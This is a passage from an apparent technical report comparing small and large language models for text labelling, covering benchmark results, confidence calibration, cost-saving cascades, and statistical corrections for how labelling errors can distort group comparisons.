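The likely reason is that RoBERTa was trained on labelled examples. The people who labelled the empathy data had their own idea of where weak empathy ends and strong empathy begins, and an encoder can learn that boundary from their labels. A prompt that only names the categories doesn't convey the boundary, so even a bigger model can't infer it. But RoBERTa scored only 3.0 on the dialect task, which has 23 categories, and did worse than guessing on persuasion in conversations.

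In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025) tested eight models on eight tasks and found that a specialised model often needs about 100 labelled examples on average to match a general one. Accounting for variation between training runs raises that number to 200 or 300. Fine-tuning for tasks with only two labels takes significantly more examples.

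Those numbers are much smaller than the training sets Valdes Gonzalez used. At the wage and speed assumed earlier for testing, 300 gold labels cost about $100. But the general models have improved since 2025, so the break-even point is probably higher now.

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that tuned models with as few as 360 million parameters can rival GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on some relation-extraction tasks, where the model identifies how two people or things in a text are connected. The large models had no worked examples and could output only 64 tokens, too few for extended reasoning. Many people would run a cheap labelling job this way, but it doesn't show the best those models can do.

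Size matters less once every model gets task-specific training. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, fine-tuned open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 22 datasets. These models beat smaller ones such as RoBERTa by only 1.9% on average, and took 8.5 times as long to train and run. Older methods that mostly count words sometimes did almost as well. One scored 89.8 at sorting newsgroup posts by topic, against 90.4 for the best large model, but only 34.8 against 59.3 at grading film reviews on a five-point scale. Such a method can identify a post about hockey from its vocabulary, but the verdict of a film review depends much more on how the words fit together.

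### Linguistic annotation

Linguists label the grammar or meaning of individual words. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine such tasks in modern and historical English. It covered fewer than half of the possible combinations of model and task, and only eight models did all nine tasks.

Qwen3.8-27B, one of the smaller models, is open-weight and runs on consumer hardware. It came within 2.5 percentage points of the best model at tagging parts of speech in eighteenth-century letters, a task with 139 tags. On deciding whether an Old English noun is singular or plural, it scored 61%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, while the best model scored about 98%. The difficulty clearly didn't come from the number of categories.

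Mid-priced models did well here too. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the best results on two tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at classifying the uses of the word "like" in conversation.

Tichý and colleagues also found a cheap way to help weaker models. When a model had to find the dictionary form of an Old English word, a program checked its answer against a dictionary and, if the answer wasn't there, prompted the model to choose again from similar entries. This raised accuracy by a median of 6.5 points. Qwen3.8-27B gained the most, 12.7 points, but still finished last. A customer with a long list of permitted labels could use the same method to catch invented labels, but it would miss valid labels applied to the wrong item.

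The 48 models include the two newest small ones, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The paper doesn't discuss either one separately, but the individual runs are in the project's online dashboard. Ibrahim and Zaki tested their predecessors, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Haiku 5.5 may well close part of the gap that Haiku 4.5 showed, since Haiku 4.5 was a generation behind its rivals. Small models have improved a lot since 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. GPT-5.6 Luna beats the 2023 GPT-4 scores on 14 of Ibrahim and Zaki's 18 tasks. But several of those GPT-4 scores are worse than guessing, which suggests that unusable replies lowered them, so the comparison exaggerates the progress.

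### How far to trust the scores

All 18 of the social-science test sets were public before the 2026 models came out, so the models may have seen the answers during training. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training text, which could make them look better than they would on a company's private emails. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between large and small models comes from memorisation. Tichý and colleagues keep most of their test data private to avoid the problem, although their film reviews have been public since 2005.

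Some of the gold labels are also doubtful. On a task about "-ing" clauses, the best model disagreed with the gold labels on six of 318 items. When Tichý and colleagues rechecked the labels, they found two that were wrong and 15 that were open to argument. In the Old English data, three instances of the word for "feet" had the gold label for "vessel". In the sentiment test, a film review that reads "light, cute and forgettable" is labelled positive. Two models called it negative, and most readers would probably agree with the models. When labels are this uncertain, a score of 98% may be as good as a perfect one, and ranking models by the last percentage point or two is meaningless.

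However, disputed labels don't explain every error. For the politeness task, Ibrahim and Zaki had five people's separate ratings of each request. Opus 5 and Jev made about as many mistakes on requests where the raters agreed as on requests where they didn't.

Both studies use only English, so a company that labels messages in Polish or Swahili can't assume that the gaps between small and large models will be the same. The result on Old English nouns might suggest that small models struggle more in languages with little training text, but this is uncertain because nearly every model scored over 95% on telling apart Middle English nouns.

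The prompts were also more basic than a careful customer would use. Tichý and colleagues raised macro-F1 on the eighteenth-century letters by about 10 points by replacing a detailed tagging guide in the prompt with a set of labelled letters. Neither study tested whether better prompts would narrow or widen the gap between small and large models. Many of the social-science samples are balanced, so scores on them are a poor guide to precision when the category is rare.

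### Predicting which tasks suit a small model

No one has found a reliable way to predict how far a small model will fall behind a large one on a given task. Ibrahim and Zaki tested five features of a task: the number of possible answers, how evenly the labels were spread, the length of the text, whether the item was a single message, a conversation or a document, and how poorly RoBERTa had performed on it. None predicted how far Jev fell behind the best language model. But with only 15 tasks, they could detect only strong effects, and they did not test the gap between small and large general models.

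Text length came closest to explaining the gap between small and large models, and the table offers some support for this. Two of the tasks involve labelling political leaning, one in short passages and the other in whole news articles. On the passages, the small models scored 61 to 65 and the large ones 60 to 65. On the articles, the small models scored 59 to 70 and the large ones 77 to 80, so the large models seem to have made much better use of the extra text. However, the two datasets also differ in other ways, and length can't fully explain the gap, which was also wide on changes in word meaning, where the texts are short social media posts.

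A customer can get some guidance from results on a similar task, even from another supplier's models, since the gaps between small and large models tended to appear on the same social-science tasks across suppliers. A direct trial is better. A couple of hundred labelled items are enough to reveal a 20-point gap between two models, but far too few to establish whether the large model is two points better.

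## Experiments on confidence scores and on sending hard items to a larger model

If a small model's confidence scores show which of its labels are doubtful, a program can send those items to a larger model and keep the small model's labels for the rest. In tests in September 2026, this arrangement, called a cascade, roughly matched the larger model's accuracy at between a quarter and just over half of its cost. But a cascade depends on reliable scores, and on one task most of the small model's high-confidence labels were wrong.

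### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the labels it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. A tester sorts the labels into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more labels:

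expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (labels in bin / all labels) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels:

| Average confidence | Labels | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 75% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| | | | | Total | 0.110 |

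The confidence in this example is off by 11 percentage points on average. Underconfidence, as in the last row, counts against a model as much as overconfidence.

Scores with a low calibration error can still be useless for finding wrong labels. If a model is right on 70% of items and reports 70% confidence on every one, its calibration error is zero, but the scores don't show which 30% are wrong. A cascade needs scores that are lower on wrong labels than on right ones, which is possible even if all the scores are far too high.

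### Where the scores come from

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. If it gives the token for "complaint" a probability of 70%, that number can serve as its confidence in the label. Customers can use the number only if the supplier provides it, and many don't. Ibrahim and Zaki got no usable probabilities from the services behind any of their 19 language models.

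The researchers instead added a line to the prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. The model writes this number as ordinary text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities. Most of the stated values were round numbers between 70 and 95. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, gave a negative number on 55% of items, which they treated as declining to estimate.

Decision models avoid the problem because probabilities are their normal output. Jev scores all the permitted labels in one pass and returns its choice, the label probabilities and an overall confidence score. It gave no invalid answers on the study's 7,977 items.

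TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". Ordinary reinforcement learning often rewards a right answer equally whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, which tends to produce overconfident models. TypeSafe says it aims to reward probabilities that match actual outcomes. It has not published the reward formula, the training data or the model's design, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of text the calibration should hold for.

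An independent developer released an open-weight imitation of Jev four days after Jev came out, based on a guess at its method. The reward in training is the outcome minus the probability that the model gave to its chosen label. If the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer at 60% gets a reward of 0.4 and a wrong one gets −0.6. Training then raises the probability where the model is right more often than that probability implies, and lowers it where the model is right less often. The imitation's calibration error was 0.128, slightly lower than Jev's, but its scores barely separated right labels from wrong ones.

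### Results on 15 tasks

The table gives each model's median over the 15 main tasks. The "corrected" column shows the error after a simple adjustment, explained below.

| Model | Calibration error | Corrected | Items with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 26% | 86% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.121 | 38% | 82% |
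| Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 0.132 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.215 | 0.089 | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.127 | 76% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.312 | 0.060 | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.133 | 86% | 64% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the worst calibration. On a typical task, it reported at least 90% confidence on 86% of items but was right on only about 64% of those. Haiku 4.5, which is similarly accurate overall, reported high confidence far less often and was usually right when it did.

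The supplier seems to matter more than model size. The large GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Haiku, and of the 19 language models, only Anthropic's Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 beat Jev. Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted that Jev would beat every language model, because earlier research had found that when models state their confidence in words, it is usually too high.

Anthropic's lead depends partly on how error is measured. When the researchers put equal numbers of items in each bin, Sonnet 5's error rose from 0.075 to 0.156, slightly worse than Jev's. Opus 5's error was 0.089, still better than Jev's.

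The correction is easy if labelled examples are available. The researchers converted each confidence score to log-odds, divided by a constant and converted it back, choosing the constant that best fitted the three pilot tasks. Luna's constant was about 6, which turns a stated 95% into 62%. That cut its calibration error from 0.333 to 0.133. Llama 4 Scout, an inexpensive open-weight model, went from being nearly the worst calibrated to being better calibrated than Opus 5. The correction brings confidence scores closer to actual accuracy, but it keeps the items in the same order, so it can't help a cascade pick out the wrong labels.

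### Confidently wrong about empathy

Jev failed badly on one task, grading empathy in peer support, and the medians don't show it. It was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items, but its accuracy on those was only 38%, almost the same as its 37% on all items. Guessing would get 33%. Jev put 422 of the 498 replies in the lowest of the three grades, although the correct grades were evenly split, with 166 replies in each.

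Passing these items to a larger model would not have helped. Opus 5 was right on 39% of them and had a calibration error of 0.514. All 19 language models had calibration errors between 0.48 and 0.64 on this task, so confidence scores from the best-calibrated models were no more useful for spotting mistakes than scores from the others.

The researchers expected Jev to do badly on dialect features in Indian English because its training data probably contained little such text. Its calibration error on that task was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison. Haiku 4.5 had an error of 0.031 on misinformation but 0.502 on the dialect task. A customer who has checked a model's calibration on one task therefore knows very little about its calibration on another.

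### How a cascade saves money

The small model first labels every item and gives each label a confidence score. The program keeps the labels at or above a threshold, such as 80%, and sends the remaining items to the larger model, whose labels replace the small model's. Every item incurs the small model's price, and the items passed on incur the larger model's price as well:

cost per item = small model's price + share passed on × larger model's price

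In the study, Jev cost $0.027 per 1,000 items and Haiku 4.5 cost $0.443. Haiku is the larger model here, though it is small by its supplier's standards. If Jev sends 40% of the items to Haiku, 1,000 items cost $0.027 + 0.40 × $0.443 = $0.204, or 46% of the price of using Haiku for everything. Using both models stays cheaper than using Haiku alone until Jev sends on about 94% of the items.

A cascade saves less when the two models' prices are close. At late-2026 list prices, labelling the million texts in the earlier example costs $21 with Jev and $55 with Haiku 5.5. A cascade that sends 40% of the texts on from Jev to Haiku 5.5 would cost $43 and save only $12, which is hardly worth the effort of setting it up. Sending the same share on from Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5 would bring the total to $935, compared with $2,200 for Opus 5.5 alone.

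### Cascades that beat the larger model

Ibrahim and Zaki calculated the results of cascades from Jev to three language models, using the labels and bills they had already collected. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the larger model and a threshold of 80%, the cascade cost 56% as much as Gemini alone and had a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with Gemini's 67.8%. The cascade to Haiku 4.5 cost 27% as much as Haiku alone and was more accurate, at 63.9% compared with 62.2%. The cascade to Gemma 4 31B, a cheap open-weight model from Google, was also more accurate than the larger model alone, at 63.8% compared with 62.6%.

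It may seem odd that adding a weaker model can improve on a stronger one. The larger model's labels are the same in both arrangements for the items passed on, so only the items that Jev keeps can make a difference:

gain in accuracy = share kept × (small model's accuracy on kept items − larger model's accuracy on the same items)

If the two models make different mistakes, the small model can be less accurate overall but more accurate on the items where it is most confident. If Jev keeps four-fifths of the items and is two points more accurate than Haiku on those, the cascade is 1.6 points more accurate than Haiku alone, which is about what the study found. The models' mistakes differed most on the dialect task, where only Jev was right on 106 of the 266 items and only the best language model was right on 40.

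The gains of one or two points may be partly luck, because the researchers tried six thresholds on the same items they used to measure accuracy, while a customer has to choose one in advance. The savings are more secure with Gemini than with Gemma. The cascade to Gemini would still cost 54% to 61% of Gemini's price if either price halved or doubled, but the saving with Gemma disappears if Jev's price doubles.

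Fine-tuned encoders can also serve as the cheap first stage, and users can see their probabilities because they run the model themselves. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted about 10,000 survey responses into 16 topics for Walmart. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored an F1 of 96, while OpenAI's much larger but now old GPT-3.5 scored 83. Even so, sending GPT-3.5 the responses where RoBERTa's confidence was below 50% raised the score to 97.5, at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 on everything.

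That percentage amounts to little money, because GPT-3.5 could label all the responses for $16 without worked examples. The human labels for training RoBERTa cost an estimated $11,000, so RoBERTa was worth having on this job for its accuracy rather than its savings.

*Call My Big Sibling (CMBS)* (de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result outside Walmart. It combined fine-tuned encoders with open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested these cascades on 13 datasets for sentiment or topic classification. The cascades beat the encoders alone and performed about as well as the larger models with a fraction of the computation.

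### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 80% is a guess until someone tests it on the specific job. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) presents BARGAIN, a method for finding a threshold that meets a target. The customer chooses how often the final labels must match the ones the large model would have given, for example 90% of the time, and an acceptable risk of missing that target, for example 10%.

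The small model labels every item, and BARGAIN then tries about 20 confidence thresholds, starting with the highest. At each one, it has the large model label randomly drawn items from above the threshold until there is strong evidence that the two models agree on at least 90% of all the items above it. It then moves down to the next threshold. When more sampling no longer looks worthwhile, BARGAIN stops and uses the last threshold that passed, sending every item below it to the large model.

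The difficulty is that a threshold can pass by luck. A simple remedy is to demand a safety margin, which depends on the number of sampled items n and the accepted risk α:

margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With 50 items and a risk of 10%, the margin is 15 percentage points. Even perfect agreement on all 50 would establish only 85% agreement in general, so this rule could never confirm a target of 90% with that sample. BARGAIN uses a newer statistical test that also accounts for how much the results vary. If the models agree on nearly every sampled item, the results vary little and a smaller sample is enough. In one experiment on court opinions with 50 sampled items per threshold, the simple rule could not confirm 90% precision at any threshold, while BARGAIN's test confirmed it for thresholds above about 0.5.

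Testing 20 thresholds would normally create 20 chances to accept a bad one by luck. BARGAIN avoids this by starting with the highest threshold, working down, and stopping at the first failure. It can end up with a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first one that misses the target, so the 10% risk covers the whole search.

The guarantee holds for samples of any size, and even if the confidence scores are meaningless. If they are meaningless, BARGAIN sends nearly everything to the large model and saves almost nothing. In a separate test, Zeighami and colleagues added random noise to the scores in the versions of BARGAIN that guarantee precision or recall. With enough noise, those versions did little better than the simple rule. The guarantee covers only the collection the sample came from, so a company whose messages change from month to month needs new samples.

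The team tested BARGAIN on four sets of 855 to 1,000 texts, with GPT-4o mini as the small model, GPT-4o as the large one and a 90% target. It avoided 42% of the large-model calls on game reviews, 48% on court opinions and 48% on discussions between Wikipedia editors, but none on film scripts. Setting a separate threshold for each label raised the figure for film scripts to 11% but lowered the savings on two of the other sets. These percentages leave out the cost of the small model, which would lower them by up to 7 percentage points. The savings might be larger on bigger jobs, because the sample would be a smaller share of the total.

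hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, a short guide based on a talk by Shankar, suggests a sample of about 500 items. At the price in the earlier example, Opus 5.5 would label those for about $1.10. The guide describes choosing the cheapest threshold that meets the target on the sample, but the safety margin is essential. Earlier methods without a guarantee often delivered precision below 65% when the target was 90%. A follow-up method, Task Cascades, also rewrites the prompt as simpler questions and shows the cheap model only the most relevant parts of a long document. According to hamel.dev, this cuts costs by a further 48.5% on average.

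### Errors that a cascade misses

A cascade sends on only the items on which the small model has low confidence, so it misses errors made with high confidence. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that if people labelled every item on which Jev was less than 90% confident, and made no mistakes, median accuracy would reach 94.4%. All the remaining errors would be labels that Jev gave with at least 90% confidence. At 5 cents to $1 per label, the human labelling would cost $31 to $625 per 1,000 items classified. With Luna and the same threshold, about 31% of all items on a typical task would keep an unchecked wrong label.

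Rare categories make this worse. In the earlier example of a million messages, the model missed 50 of the 1,000 real threats. If it labelled those 50 harmless with high confidence, they would never reach the larger model. Even a random sample of 500 unflagged messages would usually contain none of them.

The version of BARGAIN that guarantees recall doesn't fully solve this. Zeighami and colleagues proved that when positive items are rare, any method of this general kind that guarantees high recall on every possible dataset will have low precision on some of them. They therefore let the customer weaken the guarantee so that it ignores positives in the range of scores where they are very sparse. This worked well on their datasets, where few positives had low scores, but if the positives are threats, those few could be the most important ones to find.

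BARGAIN's accuracy target also measures agreement with the large model, not correctness. If the large model is right on 80% of items in a two-label task and the cascade agrees with it on 90%, the cascade's true accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Mistakes that both models make count as successes, and these may be common when a supplier has trained the small model on the large one's answers.

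A customer can have people label the sample instead. The same statistical test then shows how often the small model is correct on the items it keeps, though the large model's accuracy on the rest still needs a separate check. At the wage and speed assumed earlier, 500 human labels would cost about $167, which is three times the Haiku 5.5 bill for a million items but less than a tenth of the Opus 5.5 bill.

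## How labelling errors change the conclusions drawn from the labels

A model can label 94% of texts correctly and still reverse the finding of a study that uses its labels. Researchers and companies often label texts to compare groups or periods, for example to see whether complaints rose after a price increase. The comparison can be wrong if the model makes different mistakes in each group or period, and an overall accuracy score doesn't show whether it does.

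### Two groups and one formula

The share of texts that a model flags depends on how common the category is, the model's recall and its false-positive rate:

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The first part is the real cases that the model finds, and the second is the harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Suppose that threats make up 10% of the posts in group A and 12% in group B:

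| | True share | Recall | False-positive rate | Observed share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 93.5% |
| Group B, same error rates | 12% | 80% | 5% | 14.0% | 93.2% |
| Group B, fewer false positives | 12% | 80% | 3% | 12.2% | 95.0% |

If the model has the same error rates in both groups, the measured difference between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. If it makes fewer false positives in group B, group A wrongly appears to post more threats, even though the model is more accurate than it was with equal error rates.

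Labelling more posts doesn't help, because a bigger sample reduces only random variation. With 10,000 posts per group, the reversed difference of about 0.3 points has a margin of error of 0.9 points, so a careful researcher would report no clear difference. With a million posts per group, the margin falls below 0.1 points and the wrong answer becomes statistically significant. At late-2026 prices, Haiku 5.5 would label those two million posts for about $110. (The formula also assumes that every post gets a label. If the model refuses more often in one group, the missing items can distort the comparison too.)

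Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a similar problem with 10,000 patient records and a new drug that raises the risk of a side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on their regression's scale. An annotator that got 15% of labels wrong at random gave an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was about 94% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects in patients on the new drug and almost none in the other patients. Its labels gave 0.37, which makes the drug look much safer than it is. A third was equally accurate, but the side effects it missed were mostly in the other patients, and its labels gave 1.43.

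### How often the conclusions are wrong

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model or prompt leads to a false conclusion. They call this "hacking", whether it is accidental or deliberate. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two sets of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The team ran each comparison with the gold labels and again with the labels from each model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference when the gold labels didn't, showed none when the gold labels did, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

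| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 32% | 5% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

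The first column covers hypotheses where the gold labels showed no difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where the gold labels showed a difference. The overall risk weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally.

The smallest Llama model was hardly better than random labels at avoiding wrong conclusions. But GPT-4o mini's risk of a wrong conclusion was only two points higher than GPT-4o's, so paying for the larger model would have reduced the risk very little. The usual significance threshold is meant to limit false differences to 5%, but every model's rate was several times higher. The risk also varied widely by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and framing. On one task, the risk was 50% despite a weighted F1 score of 93.

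These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current small models may well do better. The measure is strict, because it counts even a tiny change as an error if it crosses the significance threshold. A random sample of 1,000 gold labels gave a risk of about 20% by the same measure, so the 31% should be compared with that figure. On the other hand, the team removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the labelling easier than in a real project.

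### Choosing the model that gives the wanted answer

A dishonest researcher can also try several models and prompts and report only the combination that gives the desired result. A reader who sees one model and one sensible prompt can't tell what the researcher discarded. Baumann and colleagues tested 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, or roughly 90 to 126 combinations. For 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination produced a false one. Where a real difference existed, at least one combination hid it for 98% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68%. With only the seven best models, false differences were still possible about 70% of the time.

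Even an honest researcher who picks a model for convenience may get a result that depends on that choice. Yang and Wang relabelled the data from two published studies with eight models. The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44. With the models' scores, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human graders did not give the effect closest to 0.44. The second study had found that Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it links them to bad news. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

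Small changes to the prompt can also change the results. In an experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and hypotheses before they start, and report every combination they try. This makes it harder to hide unwanted results, but it doesn't remove errors that all the models share.

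### Errors that depend on the group

It is risky to assume that a classifier has the same error rates for every group. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports tests of Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier, on 7,838 texts. The classifier detected 85.1% of the hate aimed at religious groups but only 73.0% of the hate based on sexuality. If 10% of the posts about each group were hateful and the false-positive rate were 5% for both, it would flag 13.0% of the posts about religious groups and 11.8% of those about sexuality. The difference in recall alone would lead a platform to conclude wrongly that religious groups face more abuse.

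Other models have different weak spots. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested how well eight models separated hateful from harmless posts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was highest for posts about LGBTQ+ people, at 0.69, and lowest for posts about women, at 0.57. Llama Guard, by contrast, did worst on sexuality, so a customer can't simply look up which group a model will do worst on.

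Differences between real posts could explain some of these gaps, since hatred of one group may use more obvious language than hatred of another. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) controls for this by changing only the group named in each sentence. Some models recognised an attack on other groups but classified the same sentence about women as "personal dislike". This error accounted for 22 of one model's 30 misses. One model stopped counting attacks on immigrants as hate speech when given a written definition that left them out.

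Dialect can have a similar effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which the classifiers of the time were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had learned this bias from human labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. The size of the gap may not apply to current language models, but the study shows that gold labels can be biased.

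### When people disagree as well

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) questions whether a model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a person. Three doctoral students and 13 models used the same instructions to label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The paper measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

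On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61. All the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the people, including the small models Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The models disagreed with each other mostly on texts that also divided the students. For one task, clearer instructions raised agreement between the students from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

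This is good evidence that some apparent model errors are really ambiguities in the text or the instructions, but not that the labels are safe for comparing groups. Average agreement can be high even when the remaining errors are mostly in one group. Baumann and colleagues found no significant link between how well people agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of a single number when ambiguity remains. If 8% of texts are clearly positive and another 4% are ambiguous, the true share is between 8% and 12%. A finding that holds across the whole range doesn't depend on how anyone labels the ambiguous texts.

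### Correcting the estimate with gold labels

The simplest fix is to ignore the model and estimate the shares from a random sample of gold labels. In the two-group example, a researcher would need about 3,800 gold labels per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 12%. At the wage and speed assumed earlier, these labels would cost about $2,600.

Prediction-powered inference uses a smaller sample of gold labels to correct the model's result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which becomes the following for a share, with each label counted as 1 or 0:

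corrected share = λ × model's share among unchecked texts + average of (gold label − λ × model's label) in the checked sample

With λ set to 1, this formula subtracts the model's average error from the model's share. In the reversed example, the model's share would on average be 2.5 points too high in group A and 0.2 in group B when checked against the gold labels. Subtracting these errors restores the true shares of 10% and 12%. The formula gives the right answer on average for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and a well-chosen λ reduces the random error.

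In the reversed example, a model that is about 94% accurate saves only about half of the human labelling. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of gold labels needed falls by roughly R², the share of the variation in the gold labels that the model's labels explain. R² is about 46% in group A and 58% in group B, so the researcher still needs about 1,800 gold labels per group, at a cost of about $1,200.

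Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions, where the labels are the outcome that a researcher wants to explain. In its simplest form, the researcher gives each checked text a corrected value:

corrected value = model's label + (gold label − model's label) / probability of being checked

Unchecked texts keep the model's label. If people check 1% of the texts and find a false positive, that text's value becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01 = −99, which offsets about 99 similar false positives that nobody checked. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the full method on 18 tasks and found low bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should.

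The method needs accurate gold labels and a collection of texts that is complete from the start, and every text must have a known chance above zero of being checked by people. A company that has people check the low-confidence texts, as in a cascade, must also have them check a random sample of the rest to meet the last condition. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers who plan to compare subgroups to draw gold labels from each one.

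People can check uncertain items more often, as long as the calculation accounts for it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this and lets the researcher stop as soon as the result is precise enough. On a set of human votes between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels than fixing the sample size in advance, which takes at most about 385 random gold labels for an ordinary 95% interval of that width, even without a model.

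Corrections also make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that one method reduced the rate of false differences to the intended 5% with as few as 100 gold labels. But the corrections they tested raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with combining human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 gold labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk on average. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, also found that correction makes estimates less precise, but recovered much of the lost precision by combining several open-weight models. The usual formulas for confidence intervals also become unreliable with very small samples, according to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

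All these methods correct totals and comparisons but leave the individual labels unchanged. A platform can use them to estimate how many of its users post threats, but not to identify which accounts it closed by mistake.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

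The tester leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both. Suppose the model does at least as well as Anna on 80% of items, and Anna does at least as well as the model on 85%. The tester subtracts an allowance from Anna's figure because human work costs more. With an allowance of 10 points, the model leads by 80 to 75, and it beats Anna if that lead is statistically significant. The model passes the test if it beats at least half of the people, which means two out of three when the test uses the minimum of three people. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

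The test requires every person to label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement and often needs only about 100 items. It checks whether replacing some human labels with the model's lowers agreement within the group. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model and the people both make.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee sound conclusions either, as Baumann and colleagues found when they compared test results with the risk of wrong findings. A sample of a hundred items is far too small to guarantee that. In the example, a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 3% reversed the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a tester would need about 1,500 harmless texts from each group. A hundred items can show that a model is a reasonable substitute for one more annotator, which may be enough for routing emails.

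### When the supplier retires the model

A researcher who has measured a model's errors may soon lose access to it. Anthropic announced the retirement of its small model Haiku 3.5 on 19 December 2025 and shut it down on 19 February 2026. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models and acknowledges that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, two of the models in the experiment on grouping tweets, on 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are due to follow on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to use OpenAI's standard service to repeat the part of Baumann and colleagues' work that relied on these models.

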